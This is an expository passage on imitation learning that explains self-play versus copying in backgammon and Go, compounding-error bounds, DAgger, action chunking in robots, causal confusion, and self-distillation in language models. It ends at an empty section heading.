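The comparison on the raw board is unusually well controlled, because both networks had the same inputs, general design and opponent. The expert-trained network's weakness didn't come from its inputs, since the other network played better with the same ones. But the two methods differed in several ways.

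One practical advantage of self-play was the amount of data. At 50 or more moves each, 200,000 games contain at least ten million positions, hundreds of times more than the expert database. Self-play had far more to learn from even if each expert decision is counted as the 20 or so comparisons it provides. Nobody could have supplied ten million expert decisions by hand, and Tesauro didn't test whether expert-trained networks would have caught up if they had been given that many. This makes it harder to tell whether copying was itself the problem.

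Another difference is that the expert-trained networks learned which moves people prefer, while the self-play networks learned who tends to win. Tesauro could have separated the effect of this difference from that of self-play by training a network to predict the winners of recorded expert games. He suggested trying to learn from recorded games but didn't report a result.

The expert-trained networks had also learned the experts' preference for blocking, which often led to complicated positions that the networks judged badly. The self-play networks tended to run and attack instead. Tesauro suggested that copying may lead an imitator into situations it can't handle, whereas a self-taught player at least gets practice in the situations its own strategy produces.

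Finally, the dice helped self-play. They forced the program into a wide variety of positions, even if it always made the same choice in a given position. They also helped bring games to an end, so even a random player eventually received a result to learn from. In games without dice, earlier self-play programs had sometimes kept to a narrow range of positions and developed bad strategies that worked only against themselves. Tesauro thought such games would need some other source of randomness. A sceptic in 1995 could reasonably have thought self-play worked so well because of backgammon.

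### The same comparison in Go

Programmers had struggled for decades to write programs that played Go well. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. After 4.9 million games over about three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

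The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. It picked the move that a professional had played about 54% of the time, compared with about 49% for the self-play network. Although the self-play program was worse at predicting professionals' moves, it was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

This answers the doubt about dice, although AlphaGo Zero still needed some randomness, which its designers supplied by adding noise to its choices during training, much as Tesauro had proposed. It doesn't settle the other questions. Self-play again produced far more games than the human record contained. AlphaGo Zero also looked ahead before each training move, using 1,600 simulated continuations, and the network learned to predict both the winner and the moves that this search favoured. In a sense the network was still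 copying, but the search it copied played better than the network alone and improved as the network did, unlike a fixed set of human games from a server.

### Why copying looked like a ceiling

The imitation loss is lowest for an exact copy, so it counts a move better than the demonstrator's as an error. For about 30 years, for example, nearly all backgammon experts played certain opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, by moving a single piece to a point where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon chose a different move, which did better in thousands of simulated games. Top players tried it, began winning tournaments with it, and by 1995 had almost all switched. Training a network to imitate the older games would have penalized it for choosing the better move.

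Tesauro concluded that learning without human masters could be "liberating", because the program didn't inherit their mistakes. He also noted that experts had once agreed almost unanimously on many beliefs that turned out to be wrong. Copying the designer instead of an expert limits a program's skill even further. A perfect copy of Tesauro would have won half its games against him and lost to the world champions about as often as he did.

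The comparison-trained program won 42% of its games against him, which was still below the supposed ceiling, so the experiments can't show what would have happened to a copy that reached it. They mainly show that copies of a good player were somewhat worse than the player, and that self-play with far more data did better. The argument from the loss is also weaker than it looks, because an imperfect copy isn't necessarily a worse player. If a player's blunders are occasional and unsystematic, a network may learn the usual good move without the blunders. Researchers later suspected that something similar had happened when they copied pilots in a flight simulator.

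Self-play also required a task that a computer could simulate easily. A computer can play backgammon against itself hundreds of thousands of times because the rules are simple to program and always give a result. Tesauro warned that this advantage might disappear in robot control or financial trading, which are much harder to simulate. In many such tasks, a recording of somebody doing the job remained the easiest thing to learn from, despite its limits.

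## How small errors carry a copy away from what it was shown

Tesauro suspected that copying experts had led his backgammon networks into positions they couldn't handle. An early driving network had the same problem.

### The edge of the road

ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described in 1989, was a network that steered a van. Its main input was a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, and its output was a steering direction. The first version learned from artificial pictures of roads. Pomerleau later trained it on the steering of a person driving the van. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the network had no examples of how to get back from the edge, and once the van had drifted sideways, its errors could compound.

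Pomerleau trained the network on the real camera images and on copies he had shifted in software so that the van appeared to be too far left or right, or to point at an angle. For each shifted image, he calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's path a short distance ahead. He could have asked the driver to swerve and recover instead, but the network would then have learned the swerves too.

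This worked because simple geometry gives the right steering for a shifted view of a road. In many other tasks, the correction is harder to calculate. For example, a programmer can't work out how a robot hand should recover from a bad grip by shifting a picture of a cup.

### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this drift can cost. Suppose each step of a run earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the copy picks a different action from the demonstrator's, averaged over situations from the demonstrator's own runs. Researchers can estimate ε by testing the copy on recordings they held back from training. If ε is the same at every step, the argument goes like this:

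1. Until the copy makes an error, it is in a situation the demonstrator might have reached, so ε describes its chance of going wrong.
2. The chance that it has made at least one error by step t is therefore at most tε.
3. After an error the copy may be somewhere unfamiliar, and at worst it earns nothing for the rest of the run. The expected loss at step t is then at most tε.
4. Adding up the steps gives ε × (1 + 2 + … + T) = ε × T(T + 1)/2, or about half of T²ε.

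The loss can be larger if the errors come early. Because ε is an average over the run, the chance of an error on the very first step could be as high as Tε, and that error could cost all T steps. The general bound is therefore

J(demonstrator) − J(copy) ≤ T²ε

For an example, take ε = 0.001 at every step and suppose the first error loses the path for good. The average number of lost steps is

T − (1 − ε) × (1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε

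| Horizon T | Steps lost if each error costs one step | Steps lost if the first error is final | The bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 6,000 | 6 | about 5,000 | 36,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 makes the loss nearly four times as large. The last row is the ten-minute drive with ten steering decisions a second. The copy agrees with the driver 99.9% of the time, but its first error comes after about 100 seconds on average, so it loses most of the drive. The bound of 36,000 is uninformative here because the drive has only 6,000 steps to lose.

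The two middle columns use the same copy with the same ε. They differ only in what happens after an error, which a test on held-back recordings doesn't measure.

### DAgger

Pomerleau guessed which unfamiliar situations his network would meet. A more general remedy is to let the copy act, see where it ends up, and ask the demonstrator what to do there. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They called the method DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Using the notation in *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), where π* is the demonstrator and π̂ᵢ is the copy in round i, it works like this:

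1. Collect a record D of demonstrations and train a first copy on it.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy, πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step it takes the demonstrator's action with probability βᵢ and the copy's action otherwise.
3. Run the mixed policy and save every situation it reaches.
4. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each saved situation.
5. Add these new pairs to D, and keep all the old ones.
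6. Train the next copy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, keep the copy that does best on new runs.

The mixing keeps an untrained copy from driving alone in the first rounds. It has to fade, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) states that the average of the βᵢ must approach zero. The simplest choice is β = 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. In step 4, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the demonstrator in effect checks whether they agree with the learner's action and supplies a better one if not.

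DAgger's guarantee depends on how much one mistake costs. Let u be the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the copy drives the first t steps of a run and the demonstrator drives the rest. Raising t by one changes who chooses a single action, in a situation the copy has reached by itself. If the copy chooses wrongly there with probability ε, this loses at most uε on average. Going from t = 0, where the demonstrator makes every decision, to t = T, where the copy does, gives

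J(demonstrator) − J(copy) ≤ uTε

This ε is the copy's error rate in its own situations, whereas the ε in the quadratic bound was its error rate in the demonstrator's situations. DAgger keeps it small by testing each copy on the situations it produces. A training method has "no regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. So if one available policy could have answered nearly all the collected questions correctly, the copies will on average do nearly as well in their own situations. At least one copy will do no worse than that average. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that any no-regret method works, including gradient descent in suitable settings.

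The bound is linear in T only if u stays small, so the demonstrator must be able to recover from the copy's mistakes. If a driver loses three steps recovering from any steering error, then u = 3, and with ε = 0.001 and T = 200 the expected loss is at most 0.6 steps. If even a perfect demonstrator can't recover from the first error, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on two video games, with a person demonstrating Super Tux Kart, a racing game, and a planning program demonstrating Super Mario Bros. It did better than earlier methods on both. A planning program can label as many situations as needed, but a person has to label thousands that the copy got into, often without feeling how the car responds. DAgger also requires letting a half-trained copy make mistakes, which is much riskier on a road than in a game. Labelling is easier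 for language models. In on-policy distillation, one model grades text that another has written.

Errors can also compound in forecasting, because a program that predicts several steps ahead often uses each predicted value as the input for the next prediction. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes a method called Data as Demonstrator, which retrains the forecaster on its own predictions in much the same way as DAgger.

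### When longer runs do no extra harm

The quadratic bound assumes that ε stays fixed as the run gets longer. But longer recordings contain more decisions to learn from, so ε may fall. Foster and colleagues showed that this can completely cancel the effect of the horizon, even for ordinary behaviour cloning, provided it uses the log loss.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there is a finite list of candidate policies, Π, which includes the demonstrator's, and that every policy on it always chooses the same action in the same situation. Training picks a candidate that agrees with every decision in n recorded runs. Consider a bad candidate that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction p of all runs. The chance that none of the n recorded runs exposes it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). With |Π| candidates on the list, the chance that any equally bad one survives is at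 most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives

p = log(|Π|/δ)/n

With a million candidates, a thousand recorded runs and δ = 0.01, p is 1.8%. So with 99% confidence, the chosen copy completes at least 98% of runs without any departure, whether a run has 100 steps or 6,000.

Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that assign probabilities to actions. Their loss adds up −log π(a|s) over a complete run, which equals −log of the probability that the copy gives to the whole sequence of actions, so minimising it fits the copy to complete runs. They measure the difference between the copy's distribution over runs and the demonstrator's by the Hellinger distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the square of this distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, which doesn't contain the horizon either.

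The older result is still correct. In the earlier example, a copy with ε = 0.001 made an error in 9.5% of its 100-step runs. If training on the same number of recordings, each twice as long, keeps that figure about the same for 200-step runs, then ε has halved. The copy now loses 9.7 steps out of 200, about the same share as 4.9 out of 100, instead of the 18.8 it would lose with ε = 0.001.

The horizon disappears only under certain assumptions:

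- Some available policy matches the demonstrator exactly.
- The copy uses the same network at every step. If it had a separate network for each step, log|Π| would grow with T.
- The largest possible total reward doesn't grow with T, as when a run earns one point for arriving. If every step can earn a point, the possible loss grows in proportion to T, though no longer to T².
- The copy acts in the same environment as the demonstrator did.

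The demonstrator's consistency also affects how much data the copy needs. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, doubling the number of recordings halves the bound on the loss. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the bound may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings.

### Copies that cannot match their demonstrator

The first assumption often fails, which researchers call misspecification. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied it with a simulated dog, a humanoid and a two-legged runner that learned to move. Each demonstrator had access to the simulator's exact state, while each copy had only its last three observations, so no available copy could always act as the demonstrator did.

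Song and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, with five runs for each setting. To isolate compounding, they scaled the total reward to the same range for every horizon and divided the shortfall by the copy's average prediction error. Without compounding, this ratio should have stayed level. It rose strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning and more weakly for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such effect in similar tasks where the copy could match the demonstrator. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification, more than scarce data, may be the main reason behaviour cloning gets worse over long runs.

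Their evidence is suggestive, but it comes from three tasks and a comparison between two papers whose experiments differed in other ways. The theory still makes the explanation plausible, because more recordings reduce the error caused by scarce data but can't remove the error caused by misspecification. If that remaining error doesn't fall as T grows, the older argument about a fixed ε applies again.

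How badly errors accumulate depends on the environment. Suppose a sensor misleads the copy with probability δ at each step of a run of T steps. If the world changes predictably, the copy can soon work out the true state from successive readings, and Song and colleagues show that an ideal copy's total loss stays of order δ however long the run is. If the world changes at random, old readings may not help the copy work out the present state. The probability that even the best copy behaves differently from its demonstrator can then grow in proportion to δT until it approaches 1.

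One remedy is to copy a demonstrator that is easier to match. Song and colleagues trained several demonstrators with different amounts of random noise added to the motors. Some demonstrators trained with more noise than the test used produced better copies than the one trained at the test's noise level, clearly for the humanoid and slightly for the dog. Their behaviour was probably smoother, so a copy that slightly misjudged the situation still chose nearly the right action.

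### Continuous actions

No copy will reproduce exactly how far a driver turns the wheel, so every run departs slightly from the driver's at the first step. The argument about runs without a single departure therefore doesn't help here, and how far the copy strays depends on whether the small departures grow.

Small errors in a copy can grow exponentially. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this can happen even when disturbances to the system die away by themselves and the demonstrator behaves smoothly and never at random. The result covers every method that learns only from recordings of the demonstrator and produces a copy that is similarly smooth and predictable and has no memory.

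In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) give a simpler version that doesn't require disturbances to die away. They show that the loss can be of order 2ᵀε, where ε now measures how far the copy's action is from the demonstrator's in situations the demonstrator reaches.

A robot on a line shows where the 2 comes from. Each action adds to the robot's position, and the demonstrator stays at 0, so the record shows only that the right action at 0 is 0. Suppose the copy learns the rule "move by your current position plus ε". Its first action is wrong by only ε, but each later step more than doubles its distance from 0. Its position after one step is ε, then 3ε, then 7ε, and after t steps it is (2ᵗ − 1)ε. If ε is a thousandth of a millimetre, the robot is more than a metre out after 20 steps. A copy with the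 rule "move back by your current position, plus ε" would stay within ε of 0, yet it fits the record equally well because it makes the same error at 0.

Real robots need not behave this badly. Lazzati and colleagues note that if each action directly sets the robot's position, the growth is roughly quadratic instead. The motor controller also matters. On many robots the network chooses a target position, and the controller pulls the arm towards it like a spring with a shock absorber. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, calculates for a simple one-joint system that the long-run variance of the position error is

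σ² × stiffness/(2 × damping)

where σ² is the strength of the network's random errors. A softer spring or more damping therefore makes the same errors do less harm. Seo was explaining an experiment by Bronars and colleagues, in which soft, heavily damped settings made robots succeed more often although the networks predicted the recorded actions less accurately. The formula assumes fresh, independent errors at each step, so it doesn't cover a network that always leans the same way.

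The theorem of Simchowitz and his co-authors doesn't apply if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, which Pomerleau's shifted images were meant to achieve. It also doesn't apply to copies that change their actions abruptly, act randomly in a way that depends strongly on the situation, or use information from earlier steps. Most robots trained by imitation now use earlier information, through a technique that engineers adopted mainly because it worked.

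### Predicting several actions at once

In action chunking, the network takes one camera view and predicts the next several actions. The robot then carries out some or all of them before the network receives a new view. This usually helps a great deal, even though the robot can't correct its mistakes between views. The standard explanation was that errors have fewer chances to compound over a shorter horizon, since a run of 100 steps in chunks of ten requires only ten decisions. Two groups tested this explanation in August 2026, and both found it inadequate.

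Lazzati and colleagues compared chunking with a policy that makes a fresh decision at every step but bases it on an old view, from several steps earlier. This delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it doesn't shorten the horizon. They trained the networks on human demonstrations of simulated tasks from two standard collections, LIBERO and Robomimic. These are some of the success rates, with the best chunk length and delay for each:

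| Tasks | One action per view | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On LIBERO, the delay alone helped about as much as chunking, or more. Lazzati and colleagues offer two reasons why an old view might be better than a new one. The first is that people use memory. Someone operating a robot to open a drawer moves the gripper to the handle, waits several steps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. The view hardly changes during the wait, so a copy that receives only the latest view can't tell how long it has been waiting. The best it can learn is to pull with some probability at each step. A view from before the wait began gives it a better idea of how long the wait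 has lasted. In the LIBERO recordings, the view from ten steps (half a second) earlier predicted a person's action better than the current view did.

The other reason is that the copy had drifted less when an older view was recorded, so that view looks more like the demonstrator's. Lazzati and colleagues show that, in the smooth systems for which they proved growth of order 2ᵀ, chunks or delays of k steps reduce the growth to order (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰. This is still a very weak guarantee, but it is the same for chunks and delays.

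On Robomimic, the fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like drawing on several predictors. A network trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from the current view, from the one before, and so on, but a fixed delay uses only one of these predictions. Choosing a new delay at random for each step worked about as well as chunking on most tasks. Random delays also matched or beat chunking in three tasks on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts at each. Combining several separately trained networks raised success on the Transport task from 12.6% to 41.5%.

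Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested the role of memory more directly by changing the demonstrator. In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in. They wrote a program that did this using only the current and previous states, and trained networks to copy it from the last two views. These networks did best when the robot looked again after every action. They then added some human habits to the program, such as pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Networks trained on this version did best with several actions between looks, as did networks trained on human demonstrators. When the robot looked after every action, it often hovered over the hole, lining up the leg again and again without inserting it. Three other tasks showed the same difference between human and scripted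 demonstrators.

The same researchers tried to reduce compounding error in two ways. Collecting more demonstrations made a clear difference only at the low end of the range. With 100 demonstrations, copies of the memoryless program still did best with four actions between looks, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more. The researchers also collected three rounds of 40 corrections using a version of DAgger in which the demonstrator takes over when the copy is about to fail. This fixed many missed insertions but hardly changed the best number of actions between looks for copies of the program with human habits. The corrections also contained pauses and repeated attempts, so they may have reinforced the confusion.

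Networks did better with a longer history. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human habits, networks that received 12 to 20 views, refreshed after fewer than four actions, succeeded up to 93.2% of the time. The best two-view network, with views refreshed after six actions, succeeded 90.6% of the time. On a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, the best two-view network succeeded in 75% of attempts, and an eight-view network with views refreshed after every second action succeeded in 90%. With 20 attempts for each setting, that difference could be luck, but a second real task, slipping paper into a small bag, showed a similar pattern.

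The two groups agree that human memory is an important reason why chunking helps, but they disagree about how much of the benefit it explains. Lazzati and colleagues found little connection between how much a task's demonstrations depended on memory and how much chunking improved the results. They also report that networks given a full history usually perform very poorly, whereas Zeng and colleagues recommend longer histories.

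The amount of data may explain much of this. Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations for each LIBERO task and each real task, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more and found that compounding error mattered most in their smallest set. Longer histories also need more data, because there are many more possible histories than single views. Neither group ran the other's tests at its own scale, so this remains a guess. A 2025 result from Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues is harder to explain. They reported that long chunks helped on the Tool Hang task even when the demonstrator used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small, or that keeping only the successful runs of a demonstrator that failed about 30% of the time had distorted the data.

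### Stopping on unfamiliar ground

All these remedies are meant to keep the copy going. A copy could also stop when its training no longer covers the situation it is in, as a driver who has only driven on dry roads might pull over in a blizzard. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to decide when to do so.

The SeqRejectron method relies on the fact that many policies can fit the same record. For demonstrators that never act at random, it keeps every available policy that agrees with all the recorded decisions. It chooses one of these to act as the copy and a few others as validators. The copy stops as soon as any validator would take a different action.

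In the corridor with the mug, "step right" and "step towards the mug" both fit the recorded walk perfectly. If one is the copy and the other a validator, they agree as long as the mug is on square 5. When somebody moves the mug to square 1, they disagree on square 3, and the copy stops before taking a step. Stopping avoids a guess, though it doesn't establish what the person wanted.

Choosing the validators is difficult. If every policy that fits the record could stop the copy, it would stop almost as soon as it met anything new, because at least one of those policies would always choose a different action. With too few validators, the copy might go wrong before any of them stopped it. Goel and colleagues choose them using recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment that show the situations but not the actions, such as dashboard videos from another city.

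A small number of validators is enough. Suppose someone draws 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the copy before any of the validators do is at most 1 in 20. An argument from game theory extends this bound to any challenger, including the demonstrator's own policy, if the validators come from a suitably chosen collection. So the copy will usually stop before it does something the demonstrator wouldn't.

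Goel and colleagues prove that the copy rarely stops in the original environment and that, in the new one, it does nearly as well as the demonstrator until it stops. With n recordings of each kind, the stopping rate and the loss (as a share of the largest possible loss) both shrink roughly in proportion to √(log|Π|/n). The horizon doesn't affect this scaling under conditions like those of Foster and colleagues. A simpler method that tests each step separately would need T² times as many recordings.

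Demonstrators who act partly at random are harder to copy, because two policies may differ slightly at every step without either being clearly wrong. The copy therefore has to add up the differences and stop when the total gets too large. Reducing the error to ε can require at least 1/ε³ recordings instead of about 1/ε², and nobody yet knows an efficient way to run this version of the method with a large set of policies.

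Stopping may itself be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a copy that hands control back to the demonstrator, and limit the total loss over the whole journey, including any trouble the copy causes before the handover. But they can limit how often the copy stops in the new environment only if that environment isn't too different from the old one. If it is very different, the copy may meet the guarantee by stopping immediately.

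## What the recorded behaviour leaves out

A recording of behaviour normally leaves out the reason for an action, what else the demonstrator knew, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. When a copy does badly, the usual remedy is to collect more recordings, which helps if the copy had too few examples but can't supply information that the recordings never contained.

### The brake light

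A network might learn to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) use this example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* to show how a network can mistake an effect for a cause. The light is on during almost all the recorded braking, so the network may learn to brake because the light is on. If the dashboard were covered, the network would have to rely on the road and the pedestrians, and it would drive better despite having less information.

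Some invented figures show why an ordinary test misses this. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 decisions. The driver brakes ten times, for three seconds each, and the light follows the pedal one decision later. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong once at the start and once at the end of each braking, or 20 times, so it agrees with the driver 99.7% of the time. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off when the car sets out and only braking can turn it on.

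The brake light is an illustration. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues trained two groups of networks on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Both groups had the same design and the same demonstrations, but only one also received the demonstrator's previous action as input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. Both groups predicted the demonstrator's decisions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training.

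When the networks had to act, those that weren't given the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the demonstrator better but played worse. More recordings can sometimes fix the problem because they contain more moments when the driver starts to brake, which show that the light isn't the reason for braking. But these moments are a small share of any recording.

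Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-back driving better than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. Past positions show what the driver has just been doing, much as the brake light does. This may be one reason Lazzati and colleagues report that robots given a full history usually perform very poorly.

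### Finding the cause by experiment

de Haan and colleagues propose to find the real causes by trying out different guesses. Suppose the input consists of n separate features, such as the car's speed, the distance to a pedestrian and the brake light. Any combination of them might be what the driver responds to, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. The method works like this:

1. Train a single network on all the combinations, by hiding a random selection of features in each example and telling the network which ones are hidden.
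2. Pick a combination, let the network act with only those features visible, and note the total reward for the run.
3. After each run, estimate how much each feature adds to or takes away from the reward.
4. Keep the features that help and hide the rest.

The third step treats the features' effects as separate and adds them up. Without this shortcut the search would be impractical, since the 30 features used for Pong have over a billion combinations.

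On the two control tasks, the method identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of runs. It also helped in all three Atari games. However, it requires a reward for each run, which an imitation learner doesn't normally have, and policies based on wrong guesses have to be allowed to act during those runs. The alternative is to ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the combinations disagree most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger on the control tasks, but it didn't work on the Atari games. The researchers had also added the false cause themselves in every task they used to test the method.

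Two later methods need neither rewards nor further answers from the demonstrator. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that learns entirely from recordings, but it deals only with networks that repeat the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the situation in which a run starts, and test this on two simple simulated systems.

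### Two doors

In the brake light example, the copy could see the pedestrian. Sometimes the reason for an action isn't in the copy's input at all.

Suppose a building has two doors. Each night, someone picks one at random to booby-trap and tells the guard which one is safe. A camera records the guard opening a door every morning. The guard opens each door half the time and is never hurt.

A network trained on these recordings has the lowest loss when it gives each door a probability of 0.5, so it picks the safe door half the time. A million more recordings would only bring its estimate closer to 0.5. Its average loss stays at 0.69, which is the entropy of the guard's choices given only what the camera records. Anyone who knew which door was safe could predict every choice.

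In general, if z is the hidden fact and s is what the copy can see, the best copy is an average over the possible values of z:

copy(a|s) = Σ_z P(z|s) × demonstrator(a|s, z)

This average may not even be the best use of the information the copy has. If the left door is safe on 70% of days, a copy that matches the guard's frequencies picks the safe door 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while always choosing the left door would be right 70% of the time.

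### Treating one's own action as evidence

A copy that also predicts what happens next can make a further mistake. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, but the doors work just as well. In the recordings, every door that the guard opens is safe. A network trained to predict the whole recording therefore learns that once someone has chosen a door, that door is certain to be safe. This is correct for the guard, whose choice reveals what the guard knows:

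P(left is safe | the guard chose left) = (1 × ½)/(1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

But if the network chose the left door at random, its choice reveals nothing:

P(left is safe | do(left)) = ½

The notation do(left) means that something other than the demonstrator's usual reasons determined the action. If the network treats its own choice as it would the guard's, it will predict with certainty that the door it picked is safe, whichever door that is.

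The error can build up over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The copy doesn't know which is best, so it starts with a probability of 20% for each. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall to

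0.25/(0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13, or about 8%

If the copy treats its own play as the demonstrator's, it also counts the fact that the demonstrator favours the best machine:

(0.6 × 0.25)/(0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3, or about 33%

So a losing play made the copy more confident in machine 3. The copy made this mistake in three simulated runs. In one, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another it also settled on a wrong machine, and in the third it found the right one. In three other runs the copy treated its plays correctly, and each time it ended up playing mostly machine 1. Six runs are too few to measure how common the problem is, but the arithmetic shows its cause.

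A language model can make the same mistake because each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues. People who state a birthplace in a biography have often looked it up, so a birthplace stated in the training text is evidence of where the subject was born. If the model guesses a birthplace, it continues the text as if a person had stated it, even though the guess is not evidence that the birthplace is correct.

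Ortega and colleagues propose letting the copy choose its own actions during training and asking the demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, what they would have done at each point. DAgger does something similar, but to correct the copy's prediction errors, so it would add little if the copy could predict its demonstrator exactly. Even with exact predictions, a copy goes wrong if it treats its own actions as evidence about the hidden fact.

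Recordings alone can't provide this training. If the copy opens the left door where the guard opened the right one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording in which the guard opened the left door is no substitute, because the left door was safe that day. The researchers left this as an open problem, though they expected the effect to be small where the situation soon reveals the hidden fact anyway.

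### When a better-informed demonstrator still helps

Engineers often choose a demonstrator that has more information than the copy will ever have, such as a network that receives a simulator's exact state. This works well when the copy's own observations are enough to infer the missing information.

Song and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning that learned from only the copy's observations. When the simulated bodies moved predictably, copies trained with DAgger did best on all three tasks and took less time to train. Adding random noise to the motors generally shifted the advantage towards reinforcement learning. Giving the learner more past observations sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help the copies. This fits their theoretical result that old observations may not help in a world that changes at random.

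Copying also fails if the learner has to find information that the demonstrator already has. Suppose the building with two doors has a window through which anyone can see the trap. The guard already knows where the trap is and never looks through the window, so the copy doesn't learn to look either. A program that learned from rewards could discover that looking helps it avoid the trap.

### Solutions written with the answer in view

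Since 2025, researchers have tried the same approach on language models in a method called self-distillation. One copy of a model, the teacher, receives a problem and its solution. Another copy, the student, receives only the problem and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the equivalent of the two-door result: the best student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the solutions the student can't see. In the experiments, the teacher depended heavily on seeing the solution. When a small student had gone wrong partway through a problem, the teacher reached the right answer from the same point 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student. When the teacher was given an unrelated solution instead, its success rate fell to 32%.

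Copying a teacher that sees the solutions can make a model much worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 mathematics problems with and without solutions. With the solutions, its answers were about a seventh as long, and words such as "wait" and "perhaps" fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8. The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct answers, either all written with the solutions or all written without them. They tested it without solutions on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and MATH500, a set of test problems.

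| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

All the training answers were correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write as if it had the solution, and stopped expressing the uncertainty that had helped it detect its mistakes. The answers written with the solution in view were also far shorter, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the missing uncertainty from that of the missing working. In chemistry, self-distillation shortened the answers and improved the results. The researchers think self-distillation does less harm when the problems are similar.

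Other studies suggest that the choice of teacher matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, describes relative losses of up to 17% in reasoning models, which it attributes to the kind of information the teacher receives rather than to self-distillation in general. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) examined hard problems that teachers could solve once they had the solution. A third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half qualified as complete derivations. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports phrases such as "go back to the private reasoning DAG", which refer to notes the student never receives.

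### Stating facts the model doesn't know

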